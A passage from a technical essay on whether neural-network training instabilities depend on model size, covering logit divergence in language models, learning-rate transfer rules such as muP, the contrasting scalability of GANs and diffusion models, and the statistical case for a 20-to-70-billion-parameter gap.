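| Final loss, model A | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | diverges | diverges | 2.2 |
| Final loss, model B | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

For model A, the differences from the best loss are 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4, 7.2 and 7.2, which average 2.2. Each diverging run adds about 1 to the average, so the sensitivity is roughly the number of learning rates at which training fails. Sensitivity alone can mislead, because it would be zero for a network that learned nothing at any learning rate.

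### Logit failures in small models

Both logit failures known from large models also appeared in small ones. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits drifted to very negative values and the loss diverged. Without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, this happened at every size tested, and z-loss prevented it each time. PaLM's team had introduced z-loss for a model 225,000 times the size of the 2.4-million-parameter one.

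Attention logits also grew out of control in small models at high learning rates. Without qk-layernorm, the learning rate at which training diverged fell as the models grew, but with it even a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained to a low loss at a learning rate of 0.3. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate, with or without qk-layernorm, and they were stable at 0.3 only if the learning rate rose slowly from zero at the start of training.

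Wortsman and colleagues then separately added layers to models 512 units wide and widened six-layer models. Sensitivity rose faster with depth than with width, although at the largest size the deeper models reached a lower loss. Without qk-layernorm, attention failures became more common as models grew deeper or wider, so depth was not the only cause.

The strongest evidence that small and large models share this failure is a successful prediction. The team recorded the largest attention logit in each model after 2,000 steps and found that every run above 10,000 diverged. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating the largest logit to model size. From the curve for a learning rate of 0.01, they predicted that the largest logit in a 4.8-billion-parameter model without qk-layernorm would exceed 10,000. They trained that model, and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted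 value.

They also forced large attention logits on a network with only 10 million parameters. Its loss began to worsen when the largest logit was about 1,000. At 10,000, it did worse than a model with no attention or feed-forward layers, which could use only the current token to predict the next. Logits of that size harm even a tiny network, and larger models reach them at lower learning rates.

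Gradients also became smaller as model size and learning rate increased, which can create an apparent threshold. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained at a learning rate of 0.3, they fell to about 10⁻⁸, the size of Adam's constant ε, and the updates shrank, much as in four layers of Meta's 546-billion-parameter model. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge. A fixed constant like ε can be harmless in every small model and still cause problems once gradients shrink to its size. Developers can change when this happens by changing the constant.

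### Whether small-scale spikes have the same cause

All of this concerns slow divergence. Wortsman and colleagues did not try to reproduce fast loss spikes like PaLM's, and Molybog and colleagues doubted that small models could explain them. Molybog and colleagues argued that spikes in small models may have different causes from those in large ones and may need different remedies, so they trained such large models themselves.

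Their objection is weaker for attention logits, where measurements on small models correctly predicted a larger model's behavior. It is more serious for spikes, because very different systems can produce them. Farid describes a spike in a model with two parameters, w₁ and w₂. The curvature at the bottom of its loss valley is w₁² + w₂², and a learning rate of 0.95 is stable only where the curvature is below 2/0.95, or about 2.11. When training starts in a part of the valley with higher curvature, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the parameters then settle where the curvature is 2.01. Farid considers it an open question whether spikes in large language models work this way.

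In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) raised the learning rate to produce both fast spikes and slow divergence in language models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The fast spikes appeared in models whose normalisation layers had no learned scale factors. The team repeated one such run with and without scale factors, using five random seeds, and found that adding the factors greatly reduced the spikes. Skipping the batches that triggered spikes only postponed the next ones.

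The slow failures may appear only in long runs. Chen and colleagues trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, about twelve times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Two of these models, trained at different learning rates, had nearly the same loss for most of the run. Then the loss of the model with the higher rate began to rise steadily and did not recover. Wortsman and colleagues had found that doubling the number of steps made little difference, but their models used z-loss by default, which helps to prevent this kind of failure.

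Numerical precision determined when training failed. Chen and colleagues trained 28-million-parameter models at a learning rate of 0.1 and changed only the precision of the last layer. The version that used 16-bit numbers throughout diverged first, the version that mixed 16-bit and 32-bit numbers diverged later, and the 32-bit version stayed stable. The output logits grew in all three, so the growth caused divergence only when combined with the coarser rounding of 16-bit numbers.

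These experiments show that a model with less than half as many parameters as AlexNet can fail in this way if it trains for long enough at a high learning rate. Because the largest models usually train for longest, training duration is a strong alternative to size as an explanation for their failures.

Some chemistry models failed for other reasons. In *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space*, Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) trained transformers called MIST, the largest with 1.8 billion parameters, on molecules written as strings of text. During long runs with large batches, the loss sometimes jumped and did not recover.

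Models with fewer than ten layers never had these jumps, and the jumps seemed more likely in deeper models. Deeper models usually have more parameters too, so this pattern doesn't fully separate the effect of depth from that of size. Even so, the jumps occurred in models no more than 1/300 the size of PaLM.

The MIST team tested several other explanations. The jumps appeared on three types of GPU, with different ways of splitting molecules into tokens and different random orderings of the data. The team could not trace them to particular examples. Switching from a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers to full 32-bit precision had no effect. More weight decay only delayed the jumps. A much lower learning rate prevented them, but training was slower and the final loss was higher.

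The team did succeed by lowering the optimiser's β₂, which had also reduced spikes in CLIP, and by normalising signals before each block of layers instead of after. Higher precision fixed the failures that Chen and colleagues studied but not these, so similar loss curves can have different causes, as Molybog and colleagues warned. But both groups found the cause or a remedy in models far smaller than the ones that made such failures well known.

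### Carrying a learning rate from small to large models

A fair comparison of networks of different sizes needs a suitable learning rate for each. Searching for the best rate at full size would take a great deal of compute, so many developers use muP (maximal update parametrisation), a set of rules for adjusting a learning rate found on a small model for use on a larger one.

The main rule follows from how a layer adds up its inputs. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step. Each output of a layer d units wide is a sum of d terms, and the changes to the weights tend to reinforce one another, so a single step changes the output by about η × d × the typical size of an input. If η is 0.001 and the inputs are around 1, the output changes by 0.26 in a layer 256 units wide and by 4.1 in one 4,096 units wide. muP divides the learning rate by the width:

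η(d) = η(256) × 256 / d

The wider layer then uses a sixteenth of the rate, and its output again changes by 0.26.

When Wortsman and colleagues tested muP, the best learning rate stayed nearly constant as the models became wider, so developers can use muP to choose the learning rate for a larger model. But muP did not lower the loss or make the models less sensitive to the learning rate, and they still needed qk-layernorm at high learning rates.

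*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) extends this approach and also stops the weights from growing. After each step, its method, HyperP, rescales every large weight matrix W to a fixed overall size C:

W ← C (W − ηG) / ‖W − ηG‖

G is the optimiser's proposed update, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A step can change the direction of W but not its size. The output Wx can then be at most C times as large as the input x, so growing weights can no longer increase the logits.

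The HyperP team also worked out how the learning rate should change with depth and training length. Without a correction for depth, the best rate for a 24-layer model was half that for an 8-layer model. The best rate also scaled as 1/T^0.32, where T is the number of training tokens, so a run ten times longer needs about half the rate.

### Stability across sizes in 2026

With these rules, the HyperP team found a learning rate on its smallest models and applied it to mixture-of-experts models with 913 million to 13.3 billion total parameters. It tracked six warning signs: the size of the logits in the attention blocks and the routers, the size of both blocks' outputs, and the share of extreme values in those outputs. None got worse as the models grew. The measure of attention logits levelled off at around 200 to 220 at every size, and the peak of the router measure fell from 56 in the smallest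 model to 33 in the largest.

This is good evidence against a threshold within that range, but the range is only fifteenfold, and the result depended on the network's design. In a 16-layer version with a more common way of weighting the experts' outputs, the router measure climbed from about 25 to over 190. In two of three dense 20-layer designs, the size of the feed-forward outputs jumped suddenly after about 110 billion tokens. The smallest models trained on only 10.4 billion tokens, too few to reveal a failure that takes about 110 billion to develop.

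Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who develop Alibaba's Qwen models, state the opposing view most directly in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*. They write that models with trillions of parameters, trained on tens of trillions of tokens, meet stability problems that are "entirely absent in smaller-scale experiments". Their example is that long runs spend many more steps at the peak learning rate, which is an effect of duration. They then try to reproduce such problems in a smaller model by raising its learning rate, which makes sense only if smaller models avoid the problems under normal settings but develop them under harsher ones.

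Their test model had 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They kept its learning rate constant at two or four times the best value and counted the steps on which the loss rose more than 0.1 above its recent median. With the previous Qwen generation's design and AdamW, a common version of Adam, there were 4.3 such steps per 10,000 at twice the best rate and 183 at four times. With the Muon optimiser and a new gate that controls how each layer reads from the residual connections, there were none at four times the best rate.

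In a separate comparison at three times the best learning rate, the team used AdamW throughout and changed only whether the network had a gate. Adding the gate cut loss spikes from 32 to 3.2 per 10,000 steps. The full model, with 125 billion parameters plus another 51 billion in lookup tables, then trained without any loss spikes. The small-scale test was therefore a good guide to a model several times larger. But it does not show whether models with trillions of parameters have problems of their own, because Qiu and colleagues did not train one for this comparison.

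*IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report by IQuest Research on a language model with 320 billion total and 15 billion active parameters, offers a way to estimate where such problems would begin. For a model of size N, it defines stability headroom as

H = log(η_safe / η_opt)

where η_opt is the learning rate that trains most efficiently, and η_safe is the highest rate tested at which the loss fell consistently. If the safe rate falls faster than the best rate as models grow, the two eventually meet. The report calls the size at which they meet the critical model size. Extending the trends for its own design, it estimates this size at 572 billion active parameters, or 12 trillion in total, which is 38 times the size of IQuest-Q1.

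That is the nearest thing to a threshold in this research, but it applies only to one design and training method. A model above the critical size could still train at a learning rate below the most efficient one, but it would need more compute. The estimate also depends heavily on how quickly the ratio of the safe rate to the best rate falls as models grow. If the ratio is four at 1 billion parameters and halves with every tenfold increase in size, the rates meet at 100 billion parameters. If it falls by a third each time, they meet at about 2.6 trillion. Short tests would also overstate the safe rate if failures take a long time to develop.

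The IQuest team found its learning rate on a model 896 units wide and 18 layers deep. It then adjusted that rate using muP rules for width and depth and used it in the full model, which is 3,072 units wide and 88 layers deep. The team had checked that the rules worked over a fourfold range of both width and depth.

### An experiment that would decide the question

The published comparisons do not settle whether small networks fail in the same way as large ones. The models of Wortsman and colleagues span a factor of 2,000 in size, but the largest has only 4.8 billion parameters. K2-Horizon's models span a factor of about 400 and Meta's four models span a factor of 78, but in both sets the models differ in more than size.

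A decisive experiment would use one recipe for models spanning four orders of magnitude in size, for example from 54 million parameters to 540 billion, the size of PaLM. Researchers would decide in advance how the learning rate, batch size, depth and number of tokens should change with size, and would not adjust anything when a run went badly. At each size they would train several copies at the best learning rate and at two, four and eight times that rate, using the same definition of failure at every size. They would also train some of the small models on as many tokens as the largest one, to separate the effect of size from that of training duration.

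Nearly all of the cost would come from the largest models. At 20 tokens per parameter and the rental price of October 2026, training a 540-billion-parameter model once would cost about $77 million. Training the 54-million-parameter model on the same 10.8 trillion tokens would cost about $7,700. A team could save money by training the largest model only at its best rate and testing the higher rates on smaller ones.

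If increasing a model's size only narrows the margin between the best learning rate and the highest stable one, the ratio of the highest stable rate to the best rate should fall smoothly as models grow. Any failure in the largest model should also appear in smaller ones at higher learning rates or after longer training, with the same warning signs inside the network, and the same remedies should work. If a given training recipe instead has a size threshold, models above it should fail in a way that no learning rate or length of training can produce in models below it.

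## How diffusion models passed a billion parameters

Comparing image generators can separate the effect of a network's size from that of its training objective, the quantity that training optimizes. Until about 2020, the best-known image generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), mostly with fewer than 200 million parameters. Diffusion models then grew from about a hundred million parameters to several billion in eighteen months. If size alone made training hard, both families should have become hard to train at similar sizes, but if the objective mattered more, GANs should have failed at sizes where diffusion models trained normally.

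### Why adversarial networks were unstable

A GAN consists of two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image, and the critic D estimates the probability that an image is real. In the original version, the critic tries to raise the following quantity and the generator tries to lower it:

E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is an average over many examples. Every change to one network changes the other's task, so neither has a fixed target.

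A game with only two parameters has the same problem. Suppose the generator controls a number a, the critic controls b, and the score is ab. The generator lowers the score with a ← a − ηb, and the critic raises it with b ← b + ηa. The balance point is a = b = 0, but if both update at once, a² + b² grows by a factor of 1 + η² at every step. At a learning rate η of 0.1, (a, b) is 145 times further from the balance point after 1,000 steps. If the updates alternate, (a, b) circles the balance point without converging to it. Gradient descent on an ordinary loss such as a² + b² would converge to zero at the same learning rate.

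The critic can also learn to separate real from generated images with near certainty. Its loss is then close to zero, and its output provides little information for improving the generator.

BigGAN is the best-documented case of a large GAN failing. In *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) trained a model with 158 million parameters on ImageNet, 70 million in the generator and 88 million in the critic. Training collapsed after about 165,000 steps on average, and they had to use copies of the model saved just before the collapse. The table compares several versions by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better.

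| Version | Images per batch | Parameters in both networks | Steps before collapse | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,024 | 81.5 million | stable for 1 million | 14.9 |
| Larger batch | 2,048 | 81.5 million | 732,000 | 12.4 |
| Larger batch, wider | 2,048 | 173.5 million | 295,000 | 9.5 |
| Refined design, narrow | 2,048 | 71.3 million | 371,000 | 10.5 |
| Refined design, wide | 2,048 | 158.3 million | 165,000 | 8.5 |

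Size made the problem worse. In both designs, networks with layers 50 per cent wider collapsed in less than half as many steps. But a larger batch alone also destabilised the baseline, and the refined design collapsed sooner than the plain one although it had fewer parameters. The refinements also made the network learn faster, so the collapse may depend on how far training has progressed.

Brock and colleagues looked for the cause in each network separately. In a few of the generator's layers, the largest factor by which the weights could stretch a signal grew throughout training and exploded at the collapse. Capping this factor did not prevent the collapse. A penalty on the critic did:

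R₁ = (γ/2) · E‖∇D(x)‖²

∇D(x) measures how sharply the critic's output changes when a real image changes slightly. With the penalty strength γ at 10, training was stable, but the Inception Score, another measure of image quality, fell by 45 per cent. Even the weakest penalty that prevented a sudden collapse, γ = 1, lowered the score by 20 per cent. The team got better images by letting training collapse and using a copy of the model saved before the collapse.

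The amount of data mattered too. The critic had memorised its training set: it correctly classified more than 98 per cent of those images but only 50 to 55 per cent of ImageNet photographs it had not seen, which is about as good as guessing. When the team switched to 292 million images from a Google collection, networks with up to 356 million parameters, more than twice as many as the one that collapsed on ImageNet, stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps. So 158 million parameters was not a general limit, even for GANs.

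### How the diffusion objective works

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. The version that Ho, Jain and Abbeel introduced in 2020, known as DDPM, repeats these steps:

1. Take a training image x₀.
2. Choose a noise level t at random. Each level has a number αₜ between 0 and 1, which is lower when there is more noise.
3. Draw random noise ε, one value for every number in the image, and mix it in: xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε.
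4. Give the network xₜ and t, and have it predict the noise. Call the prediction ε̂.
5. Adjust the parameters to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖².

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.6, the noise is −1.2 and αₜ is 0.64. The noisy pixel is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × (−1.2) = −0.24. If the network predicts that the noise is −1.0, the squared error is 0.04. The prediction also gives an estimate of the clean pixel, (−0.24 + 0.6 × 1.0) / 0.8 = 0.45, which is closer to 0.6 than the noisy value was.

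To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, running the network at every step.

Predicting the noise added to an image gives a steadier training signal than a GAN does, because the correct answer does not depend on another network. The program created the noise, so it can compare every prediction with it directly. The network can't predict the noise perfectly, because many different images could have produced the same noisy image. At best, it can predict the average of all the possible answers, but that average depends only on the data and stays the same throughout training. A falling loss therefore means the predictions are improving, whereas the loss of a GAN's critic can fall because the generator is failing.

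The drawback of diffusion models is that they generate images slowly. In *Scaling up GANs for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Kang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report 2.9 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model, and 0.13 seconds for their own GAN, which runs its networks only once per image.

### Adversarial networks with a billion parameters

The closest comparison of the GAN and diffusion objectives comes from *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025), which built GANs from plain transformers and trained them on compressed ImageNet images, as earlier work had done with diffusion models. Enlarging the GANs without other changes often made them diverge, whereas diffusion transformers of different sizes train well with identical settings.

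Two changes let the team train GANs at four sizes, the largest with a 602-million-parameter generator. First, they divided the learning rate by the width, as muP does. Second, they had intermediate layers of the generator produce rough images and trained the critic on these too, because the early layers had been contributing almost nothing to the image. With both changes, larger GANs gave better results throughout most of training. This is good evidence that the adversarial objective leaves less room for error as networks grow, though it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the objective, because the GANs also needed a critic and penalties that diffusion models don't use.

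Kang and colleagues reached a billion parameters in 2023 with GigaGAN. They first enlarged an existing GAN from 28 million to 159 million parameters and found that its FID worsened from 29.9 to 34.1. Simply adding attention layers often made training collapse. The team suspected ordinary attention, because a small change in its input can change its output by any amount. They replaced the usual attention score with one based on the distance between vectors and made several other changes, such as judging images at several resolutions. The final system had a generator with 652 million parameters and a second network with 359 million that enlarged its images.

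GigaGAN took 4,783 GPU-days to train, compared with 6,250 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the same type of GPU, and had a slightly better FID (9.1 versus 9.6). But FID can be misleading, and Kang and colleagues acknowledged that the images looked worse than those of DALL·E 2, a leading diffusion model. GigaGAN showed that an adversarial network of this size could be trained, but not that it could match a diffusion model.

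Much larger GANs have since started from trained diffusion models. Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, used an 8-billion-parameter generator and a critic of the same size. Adversarial training straight from the diffusion model collapsed, so they first trained the generator to imitate the diffusion model's many steps in a single step. They also needed a penalty on the critic, but their software for splitting networks across GPUs could not compute the gradient of a gradient, which R₁ requires. They used this approximation:

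‖D(x) − D(x + small noise)‖²

For noise of size σ, this penalty is on average about σ²‖∇D(x)‖², so it discourages the same sharp changes without a second round of gradients. When the team left it out, the critic's loss quickly fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured images. Even with the penalty, the adversarial stage was short. The team kept a copy of the image generator after 350 updates, before its quality began to fall, and then trained on video for another 300 updates. The run is therefore weak evidence about training a 16-billion-parameter GAN from scratch.

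In adversarial training, the design of the critic can matter more than its size. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) used this method to turn SDXL, a diffusion model with over 2 billion parameters, into a one-step generator. Their critic combined a frozen image-recognition network with a small trainable part. Training collapsed when that part was an ordinary transformer with 54.4 million parameters, but succeeded when they used one with 54.3 million and limited how strongly each of its layers could amplify a change in the input.

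*Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) instead changes what the generator learns. In an ordinary GAN, any random input may produce any image, as long as the images look real as a group. The paper's method also trains the generator to turn each input into one particular image, as in a class of models closely related to diffusion. This made training more stable, and single-step generators with 56 and 112 layers were trained end to end without separate targets for their intermediate layers.

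### Parameter counts of image and video generators

Diffusion models reached a billion parameters without comparable trouble. The table lists the parameters trained as part of the generator separately from those in frozen text encoders, existing language networks that turn the user's description into numbers. The figure for ADM comes from Hyun and colleagues, those for the generators of GLIDE, Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 come from Kang and colleagues, and the rest come from the developers.

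| Year | Model | Output | Generator parameters | Frozen text encoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | DDPM | images | 114 million | none |
| 2021 | ADM | images | 554 million | none |
| 2021 | GLIDE | images | 5.0 billion | none |
| 2022 | Imagen | images | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 2022 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | images | 0.9 billion | 0.1 billion |
| 2023 | SDXL | images | 2.6 billion | 0.8 billion |
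| 2024 | Stable Diffusion 3 | images | 8 billion | about 5.5 billion |
| 2024 | FLUX.1 | images | 12 billion | about 4.8 billion |
| 2025 | Step-Video | video | 30 billion | two encoders |
| 2025 | FLUX.2 | images | 32 billion | 24 billion |
| 2025 | HunyuanImage 3.0 | images | 80 billion (13 billion active) | none |

The DDPM figure is for the standard model at 256 × 256 pixels. GLIDE's total includes a text encoder trained along with the generator. HunyuanImage 3.0 is a mixture-of-experts language model that produces images by diffusion.

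Frozen encoders can account for much of a diffusion model's parameter count. Imagen has 7.6 billion parameters, but its developers trained only 3 billion of them to generate images. The other 4.6 billion are in a frozen text encoder, which needs no gradients or optimiser state. In a 16-bit format, each frozen parameter takes 2 bytes of memory, instead of the usual 16 for a parameter being trained. The encoder therefore took about 9 GB during training instead of 74 GB.

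The parameter counts of diffusion models grew quickly but unevenly. GLIDE came out a year and a half after DDPM and had 44 times as many parameters. Stable Diffusion 1.5 later had less than a fifth as many as GLIDE and a better FID (9.6 compared with 12.2), although the two used different training data.

The first DALL·E, which appeared in early 2021, reached 12 billion parameters with an objective other than diffusion. It generated images one piece at a time, as a language model generates text. Like diffusion, this method gives the network a fixed correct answer at every training step. Image generators with these two very different objectives passed a billion parameters in 2021, more than a year before GigaGAN did. This supports the view that the adversarial objective made GANs harder to scale.

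### What was hard at each step

Image size was usually a bigger problem than memory for the parameters. At 16 bytes each, Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.9 billion parameters take about 14 GB, well below the 40 GB on the smaller A100. But a 1,024 × 1,024 image has 256 times as many pixels as a 64 × 64 one, so a layer of the same width produces 256 times as many activations. An attention layer that compares every pixel with every other makes about 65,000 times as many comparisons.

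GLIDE, Imagen and DALL·E 2 split image generation across a chain of models. The first network generates a 64 × 64 image, and later ones enlarge it, typically to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024. Developers can train each network separately, so the hardware never has to hold the whole chain at once. Most of the parameters can also go into the first network, which determines what is in the picture and works on a small grid.

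Latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, compresses the images first. A separate network learns to turn an image into a much smaller grid of numbers and back, and the diffusion model works only on the small grid. The compressor that Hyun and colleagues used turns a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid, which has a sixty-fourth as many positions. This made a single diffusion network practical where Imagen had used three.

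Later diffusion models had some of the same instabilities as other large networks. When the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 moved to larger images, attention logits grew until training in mixed precision became unstable. They solved this by normalising the queries and keys, as developers of large vision transformers had done.

Weights and activations can also grow slowly over a whole training run. Tero Karras and colleagues at Nvidia found this in ADM's design and corrected it in EDM2, a 2024 redesign. The growth has a simple geometric cause. If a layer's output goes straight into a normalisation step, doubling the layer's weights changes nothing, so the loss does not depend on the length of the weight vector w. The gradient is then at right angles to w, and by Pythagoras' theorem a step of length s changes the length of w as follows:

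‖w_new‖² = ‖w‖² + s²

Every step makes the vector longer. If it starts at length 1 and each step is 0.01, it is about ten times as long after a million steps. Each further step then turns it only a tenth as far, so the layer's effective learning rate has fallen by 90 per cent at the same setting. Different layers grow at different speeds, so no single learning rate schedule can correct this for all of them.

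EDM2 prevents this by keeping each row of a weight matrix at a fixed length, much as HyperP does for whole matrices. Fixing the length also makes weight decay unnecessary. The calculation applies to a single row of weights, so the problem does not begin at a particular parameter count.

### The cost of Stable Diffusion and Summer-22B

Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 6,250 GPU-days on A100s, or 150,000 GPU-hours. If the A100s ran at 35 per cent of their peak speed, training took about 5.9 × 10²² FLOP, a fifth as much as GPT-3. An H100 has about 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100, so at the same utilisation the run would take about 47,000 H100-hours and cost around $130,000 at the October 2026 rental price. Training used 3.16 billion images, counting repeats, from LAION, a collection of more than two billion images and English captions from the web.

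Ryu and Han (2025), who work at the company fal, give an unusually full account of a more recent project in *Summer-22B*. Their model generates short videos and has 22 billion parameters. They trained it on about 50 million clips, which they estimate at 500 billion tokens. The project cost about $300,000, half of it for computing. The rule C = 6ND gives 6.6 × 10²² FLOP, which would cost about $145,000 at the same rental price, close to the computing cost they report.

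By these estimates, Summer-22B used about as much training compute as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but had 24 times as many parameters. A small company could therefore afford to train a diffusion model of this size, though cost limited how long the training could run.

### Lessons from Summer-22B

Most of the work went into the data. The team cut long videos into clips of 3 to 30 seconds and removed slideshows, shaky footage and near-duplicates. They also had to limit clips of people talking to the camera so that these did not dominate the collection. Each stage of filtering improved the results, although the team did not test every filter separately.

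The network's design mattered less than the team expected. They compared five types of attention in 100-million-parameter models, tuning the learning rate for each, and found that the types differed less from one another than repeated runs of the same design did. They chose a plain transformer.

One of the alternatives, differential attention, looked promising in small models and showed no sign of instability there, but became unstable with a billion parameters. This would fit a size threshold, but the team switched to ordinary attention without investigating, so the learning rate or another setting could have caused the failure. The plain transformer trained at 22 billion parameters, even after the team removed the normalisation of queries and keys. They had fixed the length of the weight rows, as in EDM2, which may already have kept the attention logits from growing too large.

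Ryu and Han keep the rows at length 1 in two stages. Before each update, they remove the part of the gradient g that points along the row w:

g′ = g − (g · w)w

The optimiser uses g′ to change the row, which the program then rescales to length 1. Combining this with muP, the team found that a learning rate tuned on a 30-million-parameter model also worked at 100 million and 1 billion parameters. The best rate rose with the square root of the batch size and fell with the square root of the number of steps, so it stays the same if both are four times larger. The team tested these rules only up to 1 billion parameters, so applying them to the final model was a 22-fold extrapolation.

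The loss curve did not reliably show whether training was going well. In several runs it looked healthy while some weights drifted outside the size range that muP predicts, and those runs later became unstable. The team therefore recorded the size of the weights, gradients and updates in every layer.

A more basic mistake can stop a layer from learning at any size. In Summer-22B, each block multiplies its output by an adjustable gate and adds the result to its input. If the block's last weights and the gate both start at zero, each makes the other's gradient zero, so neither can change. The team added a constant of 1/√L to the gate, where L is the number of layers, so that gradients could flow from the first step.

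The finished 22-billion-parameter model scored lower than two smaller models on the video benchmark VBench 2.0. It scored 0.539, compared with 0.575 for Wan 2.2-5B, an open model with less than a quarter of the parameters, and 0.610 for a 14-billion-parameter version of Wan. Ryu and Han note that the 5B model trained on substantially more data, but the models also differ in other ways, so data may not explain the whole gap.

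### Exploding gradients in LLaDA2.0

Language models can use a form of diffusion too. The program replaces some of the tokens in a text with a special mask token, instead of adding noise to numbers, and the network predicts the missing tokens. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced such models with 16 billion and 100 billion total parameters. Diffusion language models trained from scratch had mostly stayed at or below 8 billion parameters, so the team converted existing models that predicted the next token.

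During the conversion, gradients could explode, especially when most of a text was masked. The team traced this to the mask token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. The original model was trained without mask tokens, so nothing had kept the embedding from decaying to zero. When most of a text was masked, most of the input therefore consisted of vectors with almost no length.

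A normalisation step would explain how a very small mask embedding leads to large gradients. The step divides a vector by its length, so it scales the gradient passing back through it by roughly one over that length. If a typical embedding has a length of 1 and the mask embedding has a length of 0.001, the gradient is about a thousand times larger for the mask embedding.

Bie and colleagues added random noise to each mask's embedding during the first part of training to keep the vectors from being too short. They avoided the more obvious remedy, giving the mask token a new random embedding, because they were concerned that it might disturb the rest of the trained network and make it forget what it had learned. They also changed the task gradually. The original model predicted one token at a time, so they trained it to fill in blocks of 4, 32 and 64 tokens before moving to 4,096.

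After further training to follow instructions, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.2 on the benchmarks, compared with 72.2 for the next-token model from the same family, so the conversion did little lasting damage. Although this was the largest diffusion model discussed here, its gradients exploded because the objective changed partway through training, not because of the model's size. A small model with a decayed mask embedding should have the same problem, although the team did not report testing this.

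### Whether several conditions had to hold together

Some people who train large models think networks stayed small because increasing their size helps only when five things are good enough at the same time: the objective, the data, the architecture, the optimiser and its settings, and the computing infrastructure. If any one of them is inadequate, a larger network gains little or fails to train. This would also explain why researchers were slow to discover the benefits of size, since anyone could try a larger network, but the attempt would usually fail for some reason other than its size.

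The history of image generators offers evidence on all five. The effect of the objective is clearest in the work of Hyun and colleagues, where scaling up made GANs unstable but not similar diffusion transformers. On data, Brock and colleagues found that making BigGAN wider than its standard size did not help on ImageNet, but on 292 million images, going from 208 million to 356 million parameters cut the FID from 18.8 to 13.8. On architecture, *ROAD* compared critics with almost the same number of parameters but different designs, and only one trained successfully. Hyun and colleagues also needed a lower learning rate for wider GANs. On infrastructure, Lin and colleagues had to replace a standard penalty because their software could not compute it.

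However, scaling can help even when these conditions are not fully met. BigGAN's objective and data were inadequate for stable training on ImageNet, but the wider network still produced better images before it collapsed. Progress on one condition can also make up for weakness in another. GigaGAN kept the adversarial objective and reached a billion parameters by changing the architecture and adding losses, and BigGAN became stable with more data alone.

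The view is also hard to refute, because almost any failure can be blamed afterwards on one of the five conditions. It would be more useful to forecasters if it identified the inadequate condition in advance. Even for the image generators of 2021, timing alone doesn't show which condition had been inadequate. Optimisers, residual connections and attention were already available, but a practical diffusion objective and very large collections of captioned images arrived within about a year of each other. Comparisons that hold most of the training setup fixed are more informative, and they suggest that the adversarial objective made models much harder to scale up but didn't set a maximum size.

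## Does the scarcity of models between 20 and 70 billion parameters mark a threshold?

If training became hard at a particular size, researchers should have published few models around that size. In the blog post *Growth in FLOPs used to train ML models* (March 2022), the software researcher Derek Jones noted a distinct gap in a plot between 10 and 100 billion parameters. A few months later, Villalobos and colleagues found a similar gap among their 238 notable systems, measured it as running from 20 to 70 billion, and called it the parameter gap.

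GPT-3 opened the gap in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, while the largest language model before it, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, had 17 billion. Google's FLAN lowered the top of the gap to 137 billion in 2021, and Chinchilla lowered it to 70 billion in 2022. GPT-NeoX-20B, from the research collective EleutherAI, raised the bottom to 20 billion.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

To estimate how often a gap this wide would appear by chance, Villalobos and colleagues assumed that model size s grows exponentially with random scatter:

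log s = βt + ε

Here t is the date, β is the growth rate, and ε is normally distributed noise, which makes the sizes lognormal. The formula leaves out a constant for the starting level. The team fitted β and the amount of noise to the real data and ran 10,000 simulations. Each simulation drew 238 random sizes, one for each real publication date, and recorded the widest gap that had at least ten systems on either side. The real gap is a factor of 3.5, or 0.54 orders of magnitude. The team put the probability of a gap that wide at about one in 100,000.

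That figure cannot come from counting simulations, because an event that rare would usually not occur even once in 10,000 of them. If none of the simulated gaps was as wide as the real one, the count would show only that the chance of such a gap is probably below 3 in 10,000. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the lower number.

Pooling all the systems also exaggerates how surprising the gap is. In the simulation, an image classifier from 2021 has the same chance of falling in the gap as a language model from 2021, but no vision or game-playing system had yet reached 70 billion parameters. When the team repeated the test by category, the probability of such a gap arising by chance was 0.02 for the 71 language models and 0.23 for "other" systems, a mixed group that includes speech recognition and drawing.

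Even 0.02 is too low, because the team decided to test for a gap after Jones had seen one. The simulations correct for part of this problem, since each one searched for the widest gap at any size, not just between 20 and 70 billion. They do not correct for other patterns that someone might have noticed, such as a cluster of models at one size or a gap in training compute. If there were ten such patterns, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of appearing, at least one would appear 18 per cent of the time. The result also depends on the minimum group size, since only 12 language models were above the gap and requiring 15 on each side would have ruled it out.

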